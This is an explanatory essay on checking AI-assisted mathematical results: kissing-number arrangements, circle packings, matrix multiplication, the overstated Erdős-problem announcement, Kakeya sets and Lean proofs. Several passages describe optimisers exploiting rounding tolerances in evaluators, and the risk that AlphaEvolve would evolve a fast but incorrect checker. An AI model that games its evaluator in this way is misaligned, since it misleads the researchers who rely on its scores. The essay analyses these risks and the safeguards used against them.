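Rounding can also make a valid pair fail. Two of the 24 vectors in the four-dimensional construction are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), each divided by √2. Their inner product is exactly 1/2, but a computer that stores 1/√2 as the nearest double-precision number gets 0.5000000000000001 and reports an overlap. Programmers therefore often allow a tolerance, such as 10⁻⁹. The touching pair then passes, but so does every pair with an inner product up to 0.500000001, and an optimiser whose score improves with small overlaps will push inner products up to that limit.

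Calculating with more digits, as EinsteinArena's evaluator does, shrinks this allowance but doesn't eliminate it. Whole-number coordinates make it unnecessary because the arithmetic is exact. For example, before the division by √2, the two vectors above have an inner product of exactly 1, which is the limit at that scale.

### Packings, designs and tolerances

In the circle-packing problem, the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a square. If the evaluator lets circles overlap by a small amount ε and cross the sides by ε/2, a program can take a valid packing and increase every radius by ε/2, adding 13ε to the score. Even a tolerance of one billionth adds 0.000000013, more than the margin by which Beck and colleagues beat the previous best packing. A lead that small is meaningful only if the check uses an even smaller tolerance, or if someone shrinks the circles until no overlap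 remains and recalculates the sum.

Rounding has also affected this record in the other direction. Earlier tables of circle packings gave three decimal places, so the first AlphaEvolve report published a simplified packing with truncated values, enough to improve the third decimal. Others then refined that packing and improved later decimals. Georgiev and colleagues report that a brief new run of AlphaEvolve surpassed these results, and that further gains depend mostly on computing time. The small leads over AlphaEvolve in the 20-dollar comparison, such as 2.63598 against 2.63586, may therefore be partly due to rounding in AlphaEvolve's published packing.

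For another problem, the published improvement itself depends on a tolerance. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere such that, for every polynomial up to a given degree, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its total error was below 10⁻⁸. AlphaEvolve found sets of 198 to 204 points for degree 19 and of 234 and 236 points for degree 21, which improved on the published bounds. They say that these are only high-precision candidates, and leave to future work a computer-assisted proof that could show an exact design exists nearby. An error this small is good evidence that one does, but until someone proves it, these results are weaker than a checked list of whole numbers.

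Some problems allow no numerical tolerance: a point that misses a line by 10⁻¹⁵ is not on it. When AlphaEvolve looked for arrangements with many points on many lines, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that a program could check exactly whether each point was on each line. Some arrangements cannot be drawn on such a grid, so this search could not find them.

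### Records that were not records

A valid object with a correct score may still not be new, as the uncertainty inequality shows. Henry Cohn and Felipe Gonçalves published a bound of 0.32831 in 2019, well below both AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 and the 0.3482 that Gideoni and colleagues reached later. Georgiev and colleagues cite the 2019 bound, along with an unpublished one of 0.3102. AlphaEvolve eventually got 0.3216 with a formulation based on the 2019 paper. Comparing search methods by the 0.3521 and 0.3482 results is still fair, but neither was a mathematical record.

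For a while the team also thought AlphaEvolve had noticeably improved on the best known construction of Kakeya sets in four dimensions, but they then discovered that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had published essentially the same one. AlphaEvolve had not been given their paper, but its language models may have been trained on it. Tao wrote that it was unclear whether the system had used the paper, found the construction independently, or started from related ideas. The work still gave a more precise estimate of the size of the sets.

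### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had helped design faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The best-known of these algorithms multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. News reports called it the first improvement on Volker Strassen's method in 56 years, but whether that is true depends on what counts as the same problem.

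The ordinary method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries. Strassen showed in 1969 that two 2 × 2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be cut into four 2 × 2 blocks, so one can apply his method to the blocks and again within each product of blocks. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

But Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs only 48. It uses the identity

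a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

Each entry of the product is a sum of four terms, so it uses this identity twice and needs two new multiplications, or 32 for all 16 entries. Products such as a₁a₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and can be reused along that row, so the four rows need 8 in all. The four columns of the second matrix need another 8, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46.

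These older methods rely on a₂b₂ = b₂a₂, which is true for numbers but generally false for matrices, so they do not work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both work for blocks, so the saving can be repeated at every level of a large matrix. Applied this way, Strassen's method multiplies n × n matrices in about n^2.807 steps, and a 48-multiplication method takes about n^2.792.

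In 2022, Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a 47-multiplication method for blocks, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's result is therefore an improvement for complex numbers among methods that also work for blocks, and it would be wrong to call it "the fewest multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices". The result also did not improve the best exponent for very large matrices, which is about 2.371 and comes from impractical theoretical methods.

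In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that does not need complex numbers and works in any number system that allows division by 2. People thus removed a limitation from the machine's result within about a month, much as they later did with several kissing arrangements.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

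The solutions were correct. No evaluator could have caught the mistake, which was to read "open" on a website as "nobody has solved this" when it meant that one well-informed person knew of no solution. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses "claim drift" to mean the shift from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it doesn't support. In this case, "found a solution in the literature" became "solved".

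The weaker claim also had value, because old papers may use different terms or solve a problem in passing, and Bloom had missed these papers. *Math breakthroughs, AI systems & the value of feedback* (Duraisamy, 2025) argues that language models could already serve as co-scientists even if they only connected ideas reliably to earlier work. The episode is evidence that language models can usefully search the literature, but not that they can solve open problems. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture seven months later is much better evidence that they can.

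### Published code and the list of constants

Outsiders can find such mistakes only if they can see the work. Georgiev and colleagues released a repository with constructions at full precision, some of the evolved programs, and prompts, so anyone can test a construction with a stricter program than the one that guided the search. Publication is even more important for checking novelty, because the person who recognises an old result may work in a different field.

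Since January 2026, Damek Davis, Paata Ivanisvili and Terence Tao have kept a public list of the best lower and upper bounds for mathematical constants whose exact values are mostly unknown (*A curated collection of optimization constants*, 2026). They review submissions for basic plausibility and replicability but warn that they do not certify any bound as correct, so readers should check the cited source before using a bound in research.

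If a bound has had only minimal verification, the list marks it with an asterisk and usually shows it beside the best bound without one. These are some of the entries as they stood in June 2026:

| Constant | Without asterisk | With asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak of an autocorrelation, lower bound | 1.2802 | 1.292 |
| Exponent in the unit-distance problem, lower bound | 1.014 | 1.03583 |
| Area of the largest moving sofa, upper bound | 2.37 | 2.2195 |
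| Common subsequences of random binary strings, lower bound | 0.792666 | 0.79970 |

An asterisk does not mean that a bound is probably wrong. The sofa bound has one, although Georgiev and colleagues treat Jineon Baek's proof of it as having solved the problem. A bound can lose its asterisk once the evidence improves, for example when a journal publishes the proof. Asterisks apply to bounds found by people as well as by machines, which is sensible because the risk of error depends on how much checking a result has had.

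Readers need to check the list itself. In June 2026, its log of recent changes described two new lower bounds as upper bounds, although the table had at least one of them in the correct column.

No one can work out an error rate from cases like these, because they became known only when a score was impossible, a specialist recognised an old result, or the researchers reported their own mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues reported theirs unusually openly, which is partly why AlphaEvolve features so prominently here. Systems whose developers publish only a final number may have the same problems without anyone outside knowing.

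## From a checked object to a proof

An exact finite calculation is enough to show that an arrangement exists. Claims that it is the largest possible, or that a pattern holds for infinitely many cases, need a proof. Proofs can contain mistakes, but a formal proof guards against most of them.

### Validity in whole numbers

The 24 vectors in dimension 4, with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the other two equal to 0, are easiest to check before scaling them to length 1. Each has squared length 1 + 1 = 2, so two of them are at least 60 degrees apart if their inner product is at most 1. There are three cases for two different vectors:

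- If their nonzero coordinates are in the same two places, their signs differ in one place, which gives 0, or in both, which gives −2.
- If they share exactly one place, the inner product is 1 or −1.
- If they share no place, it is 0.

The inner product is therefore at most 1. The calculation needs no rounding, so it proves that the kissing number in dimension 4 is at least 24.

The same method works for hundreds of thousands of vectors, although their lengths may differ. In Lin's arrangement in dimension 39, some vectors have squared length 39 and others 32. The limit for the inner product is half the product of the two lengths, which is √1248/2, an irrational number. Lin's checking program avoids the square root by squaring both sides. It accepts a pair if

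⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 0 or 4⟨x, y⟩² ≤ |x|²|y|².

Inner products between these two kinds of vector are at most 16, and 4 × 16² = 1,024 is less than 39 × 32 = 1,248. The test also rejects a repeated vector, because the left side is then four times the right side.

In dimension 38, some coordinates contain √2. Lin replaces each coordinate √2·t with two coordinates, t and t. This adds 14 dimensions but changes no inner product, since √2·s × √2·t = st + st. Some of the resulting whole numbers are around 10¹⁷. Whole-number arithmetic is exact only if the results fit in the bits available, and the products of these numbers don't fit in the usual 64, so the program uses 128 bits for them.

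The program shares no code with the search. It builds every point and tests every pair, from 62 billion pairs in dimension 32 to 296 billion in dimension 39. All seven dimensions together take about five minutes on a laptop. Lin also has a shorter check based on the structure of the arrangement. In dimension 32, once the fixed layer of 131,072 vectors has passed its own test, this check only needs to confirm that no two of the 1,713 sets of eight coordinates share more than four, which takes 1,466,328 comparisons. Lin published the sets with a digital fingerprint of each file so readers can confirm they have the right data.

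A construction can also come without coordinates. PackingStar works with a Gram matrix, the table of all inner products between the vectors, and there may be no vectors that fit a given table. Suppose three unit vectors have inner product −3/5 with each other. The squared length of their sum would be 3 + 6 × (−3/5) = −3/5, but a squared length can't be negative. If the inner products are −1/2 instead, the squared length is 0, so the vectors add up to zero and their endpoints form an equilateral triangle.

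Besides comparing the entries of a Gram matrix with 1/2, a checking program must therefore confirm that no combination of the vectors would have a negative squared length and that the vectors fit into the stated dimension. If all the entries are fractions, it can do both exactly, by the same kind of elimination used to solve systems of linear equations.

Ma and colleagues report several arrangements of 1,146 points in dimension 13 whose Gram matrices contain only rational numbers. The best earlier arrangement of this kind, from 1971, had 1,130 points. The overall record in dimension 13 is 1,154, so the new arrangements are records only among those with rational Gram matrices.

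### Coordinates known only approximately

Some arrangements have no convenient exact coordinates. In dimensions 26 to 31, Takhanov and Yun used rotations found by numerical search to make room for extra points. They checked the result with interval arithmetic. In this method, a program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds outward at every step, so the true value always stays between the bounds.

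Suppose the bounds for 1/√2 are 0.7071 and 0.7072. Its square then lies between 0.49999 and 0.50014. The true value is exactly 1/2, but the interval also contains numbers slightly above and below 1/2, and it still would if the bounds had more digits. Interval arithmetic can therefore prove that there is a gap between two spheres, but it can't prove that they touch.

An arrangement usually has some pairs of spheres that touch and some that don't, so Takhanov and Yun combine intervals with exact reasoning. In dimension 31, they add points in pairs of the form (½u, (√3/2)v) and (−½u, (√3/2)v), where u and v are unit vectors. The inner product of such a pair is −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, so the two spheres touch whatever u and v are. A point (w, 0) from the part of the arrangement that did not move has inner product ±½⟨w, u⟩ with them, which cannot exceed 1/2. They need intervals only for pairs that depend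 on the rotation, where the upper bounds on the inner product are 0.49987 and 0.49939. These bounds also account for rounding in the stored rotation matrix, which means it is not exactly a rotation.

Some margins are much smaller. In dimension 26, the closest pairs between the rotated and unrotated parts come within about 0.000000017 of the limit. That is still about a hundred million times the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the interval method still works. Yang and colleagues similarly use outward-rounded intervals for their extra point in dimension 25, and rely mainly on exact arithmetic elsewhere.

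An arrangement that breaks the condition even slightly is invalid. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, the paper that raised the record in dimension 12 to 841, also reports a set of 842 points whose largest inner product is 0.500901, so its closest directions are about 59.94 degrees apart instead of the required 60. The team has not managed to turn this set into a valid arrangement, so the record is still 841. The agents on EinsteinArena did turn an arrangement that narrowly failed into a valid one by rounding to whole numbers, but rounding is not guaranteed to work.

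### Delsarte's bound for a fixed set of angles

Even an exact check proves only a lower bound, and Takhanov and Yun note that their unsuccessful searches do not rule out further points.

Proving an upper bound requires a method such as Delsarte's, which settles the kissing number in dimension 8. Delsarte first used it in the 1970s to bound the size of binary codes, and in 1977 he, Goethals and Seidel applied it to points on a sphere, as *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) recounts. The method becomes simpler if the points may form only a few fixed angles.

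Let C be the list of allowed cosines, and write a polynomial f as

f(t) = f₀ + f₁Q₁(t) + f₂Q₂(t) + …

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the Gegenbauer polynomials for dimension n. The first two are Q₁(t) = t and Q₂(t) = (nt² − 1)/(n − 1). For any set of unit vectors, the sum of Qₖ(⟨x, y⟩) over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is never negative. For Q₁, this sum is the squared length of all the vectors added together. The bound is as follows: if f₀ is positive, none of the other coefficients is negative, and f(t) ≤ 0 for every t in C, then the set has at most f(1)/f₀ vectors.

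In the smallest useful case, the only allowed cosine is −1/2. Take f(t) = t + 1/2, so that f₀ = 1/2, f₁ = 1, f(−1/2) = 0 and f(1) = 3/2. The bound is 3/2 divided by 1/2, which is 3.

To see why, we can add up f(⟨x, y⟩) over all ordered pairs of N such vectors. Pairs of different vectors add 0, and each vector paired with itself adds 3/2, so the total is 3N/2. The total also equals N²/2 plus the squared length of the sum of the vectors, so it is at least N²/2. Therefore N is at most 3. The equilateral triangle has three vectors, so the maximum is exactly 3 in every dimension from 2 up.

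Limiting the allowed cosines can change the maximum number of vectors. If every pair of vectors in the plane must have cosine exactly 0, at most two vectors are possible, for example one pointing north and one pointing east. The polynomial f(t) = t² proves this, because f₀ is 1/2 and f(1) is 1. If the cosines may take any value up to 0, vectors pointing south and west can be added, and the maximum is 4.

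### PackingStar's optimality theorems

Ma and colleagues prove four results of this restricted kind, for variants of the kissing problem in which the largest allowed cosine is 1/4 or 1/5 instead of 1/2. The points then correspond to spheres that all touch three mutually touching spheres (for 1/4) or four (for 1/5), instead of just one.

| Dimension | Allowed cosines | Points found | Upper bound for these cosines |
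|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1/2, −1/8, 1/4 | 81 | 81 |
| 20 | −1/2, −1/8, 1/4 | 405 | 405 |
| 21 | −1/2, −1/8, 1/4 | 567 | 567 |
| 22 | −1, −1/5, 1/5 | 352 | 352 |

One polynomial proves the first three upper bounds:

p(t) = (t − 1/4)(t + 1/8)(t + 1/2).

This polynomial is zero at all three allowed cosines. Its value at 1 is 3/4 × 9/8 × 3/2 = 81/64, and its constant coefficient p₀ is (24 − n)/(64n). The other coefficients are positive in every dimension below 24, so the bound is 81n/(24 − n). For n = 12, 20 and 21, this gives 81, 405 and 567. In dimension 22, the polynomial (t + 1)(t² − 1/25) gives a bound of exactly 352.

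The proof depends on the restriction because p(t) is positive between −1/2 and −1/8. Pairs with a cosine of −0.3, for instance, would add a positive amount to the total, and the argument would fail. The theorem therefore does not exclude a larger arrangement that uses other angles.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the same arrangements may be optimal even without the restriction, because they are so symmetric and the same cosines keep recurring, but they call this an open question. The 81-point arrangement appears to be an exception, since they list it in a supplementary table as not optimal for its largest cosine. An optimal arrangement also need not be unique. PackingStar found at least 31 different arrangements of 81 points with the same three cosines.

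In dimension 22, Ma and colleagues also considered the cosines −3/5, −1/5 and 1/5. Delsarte's method gives an upper bound of 371 points for this set, which doesn't rule out an arrangement of more than 352. Semidefinite programming, a stronger method, adds conditions on triples of points and lowers the bound to 336. The 352-point arrangement therefore has more points than any arrangement restricted to these cosines. Neither bound covers an arrangement that uses both −1 and −3/5.

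They also ran the stronger method on the four arrangements in the table, using numbers with 256 binary digits. For the 81 points, the computed bound exceeds 81 by about 10⁻¹⁸. Since the number of points is a whole number, any bound below 82 would rule out an 82nd point. Rounding could still make the computed solution violate one of the method's conditions slightly, and Ma and colleagues describe how to convert it into an exact solution. They call this conversion optional, and it is for these four results, because the two polynomials above prove the same bounds in exact arithmetic.

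### From a pattern to a theorem about all primes

Some claims cover infinitely many objects. In geometry modulo a prime p, where every coordinate is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, a Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction. The plane modulo 3 has nine points and four directions, and its smallest Kakeya set has seven points. For larger primes and higher dimensions, the aim is a rule that produces a small Kakeya set for every prime of some type.

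Georgiev and colleagues used three Google systems on this problem. AlphaEvolve, in generaliser mode, searched for programs that produced small Kakeya sets for many large primes. When a program worked for a wide range of primes, the team asked Deep Think for a formula for the size of the sets and a proof of it. They then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. For one three-dimensional construction, AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, turned Deep Think's argument into a complete proof in Lean.

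One of the three-dimensional constructions shows that p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points are enough for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. Counting directly gives the same number, since the four layers with first coordinate 1, 2, 3 or 4 have 9 points each and the layer with first coordinate 0 has 17. Agreement for several primes makes a mistake in the formula unlikely, but only a proof can establish the formula for every such prime.

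In higher dimensions, the team had to do more of the checking.

| Dimension | Number of points that is enough | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 | Comparison with actual sizes; a Lean proof for one construction |
| 4 | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, with an error of order p^(3/2) | By hand |
| 5 | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256, with an error of order p^(5/2) | By hand |

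Deep Think's proof in dimension 4 involved elliptic curves, whose number of points modulo p varies irregularly with p, so the size has no simple exact formula. This also ruled out the easy check, because "an error of order p^(3/2)" means an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). If nobody states the constant, no list of actual sizes can contradict the claim.

AlphaProof also could not formalise the proof, because it could handle only arguments that relied on facts already in mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The three-dimensional proofs, by contrast, mostly needed long but fairly elementary counting. As the mathematics became harder, the team lost both automatic checks and had to read the proofs themselves.

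The theorems improve earlier results only slightly. In each of the three dimensions covered, the two largest terms in the size formula were already known, and AlphaEvolve's sets improve or may improve the smaller ones. The theorems also do not prove that these sets are the smallest possible. For p = 5 in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set has 53 points, while the proved lower bound for a Kakeya set is 39.

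### A fast checker and a slow one

A single finite object can also prove something about infinitely many cases if a separate argument extends it to every size. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) reports using AlphaEvolve to find such objects in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve.

One of these problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to split the vertices of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. The team proved that guaranteeing more than about 98.7% of the best possible number is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. The earlier threshold was 85/86, or about 98.8%.

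The proof starts from systems of equations that are known to be hard to solve even approximately. It replaces each equation with a small network called a gadget. If the equation holds, a good split can separate more of the gadget's connections than if it fails, and a larger difference gives a stronger theorem. One gadget is enough for systems of every size because the same replacement is made for each equation. Similarly, an older gadget for another problem replaces a condition of the form "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" with ten simpler conditions, seven of which can be met if the original holds, but at most six otherwise.

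Scoring a gadget is slow. The final one for MAX-4-CUT has 19 vertices, which can be assigned to groups in 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways. The team therefore had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checker as well. Its version was about 10,000 times as fast on gadgets of this size, partly because it could discard large sets of assignments without examining each one.

AlphaEvolve could have produced a checker that was fast because it was wrong, another case of a search exploiting its evaluator. To guard against this, the team tested each new checker on networks from 20 random models and had a separate language model judge the code. Either safeguard alone let incorrect checkers through, but after inspecting the results, the team judged the two together to be enough. Brute force was too slow to provide the correct answers for large networks, so the team took them from earlier evolved checkers that had passed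 the tests.

Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that goes through every case, so their theorems do not rely on the chain of evolved checkers, which would be weak support. The brute-force program would have exposed the error if the fast checker had overrated a gadget. If the fast checker had underrated one, the team might have missed a stronger result, but no published theorem would be false.

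For another result, the researchers wanted networks with a large cut, meaning a split into two groups with many connections between them. Finding the largest cut of a big network can take exponential time, so they had AlphaEvolve supply a cut along with each network. A program then only has to count the connections across that cut to prove that the largest cut is at least that big. With this approach, and a similar one for sets of unconnected vertices, they found useful networks of up to 163 vertices, whereas earlier constructions had at most 12.

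These networks improve the known limits on what efficient algorithms can certify about random networks, but only if an unproved conjecture is true. Checking the networks more carefully would not remove that condition.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, starting from a few axioms. A small core program does the checking, so the result does not depend on how long the proof is or who wrote it. Such checking is most useful for long arguments that few people would read closely, such as the counting in the three-dimensional Kakeya proofs.

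The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to state that 605 spheres fit around a central one in dimension 11, and writes, "There is a list of 605 unit vectors in which any two different vectors have an inner product of at most 1/2." This is easy to prove, because the list may contain the same vector 605 times, which leaves no two different vectors to compare. The condition should apply to the vectors at any two different positions in the list. Lean would accept a proof of the faulty statement, and only a person who compares the statement with the kissing problem would notice the error.

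The statement is usually much easier to read than the proof, but readers also have to read every definition it depends on and check whether the author added any assumptions. For example, a formal proof that a bound follows from a conjecture is correct whether or not the conjecture is true.

Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new. If AlphaProof had managed to formalise the proof for the four-dimensional Kakeya sets, Lean would have accepted it, and nothing in its output would have shown that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same construction.

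### When the object is enough

For a lower bound, an object that anyone can re-check largely removes the need for a separate proof, because the finite check is the proof. A Lean version of Lin's calculation would protect against a bug in the checking program, but the program is simple, uses whole numbers, and agrees with a second check based on a different argument. Requiring a formal proof before accepting the record in dimension 32 would therefore add little.

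The objection is weaker for very large arrangements. The record in dimension 49 has more than 52 million points, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Testing every pair would take the same laptop about five days at the speed of Lin's check. In dimension 43, Yang and colleagues start from vectors of a highly symmetric lattice in dimension 48. Instead of listing them all, they use identities that hold for the lattice to prove how many have the required properties, so their record depends on a theorem as well as on finite data.

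A proof can also cover points that nobody has chosen yet. In dimension 38, Yang and colleagues and later Lin added vectors from the Leech lattice, a very regular grid of points in dimension 24. In Lin's scale, an added vector v has squared length 48, and the existing points it might conflict with contain lattice vectors u of squared length 32. The squared distance between any two different lattice points is at least 32, so 48 + 32 − 2⟨v, u⟩ ≥ 32. This gives ⟨v, u⟩ ≤ 24, which is exactly the limit.

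This one line replaces about eight billion comparisons for Lin's 13,710 added points. It also applies to all 16,773,120 lattice vectors of squared length 48, so Lin only had to make sure the new points did not conflict with each other.

Yang and colleagues write that finding a better arrangement is "only one part of mathematical discovery", and that one should also ask why it exists and whether the idea generalises. The answers can lead to the next record. In dimension 25, Takhanov and Yun made room for two more spheres by studying the inequalities behind PackingStar's arrangement.
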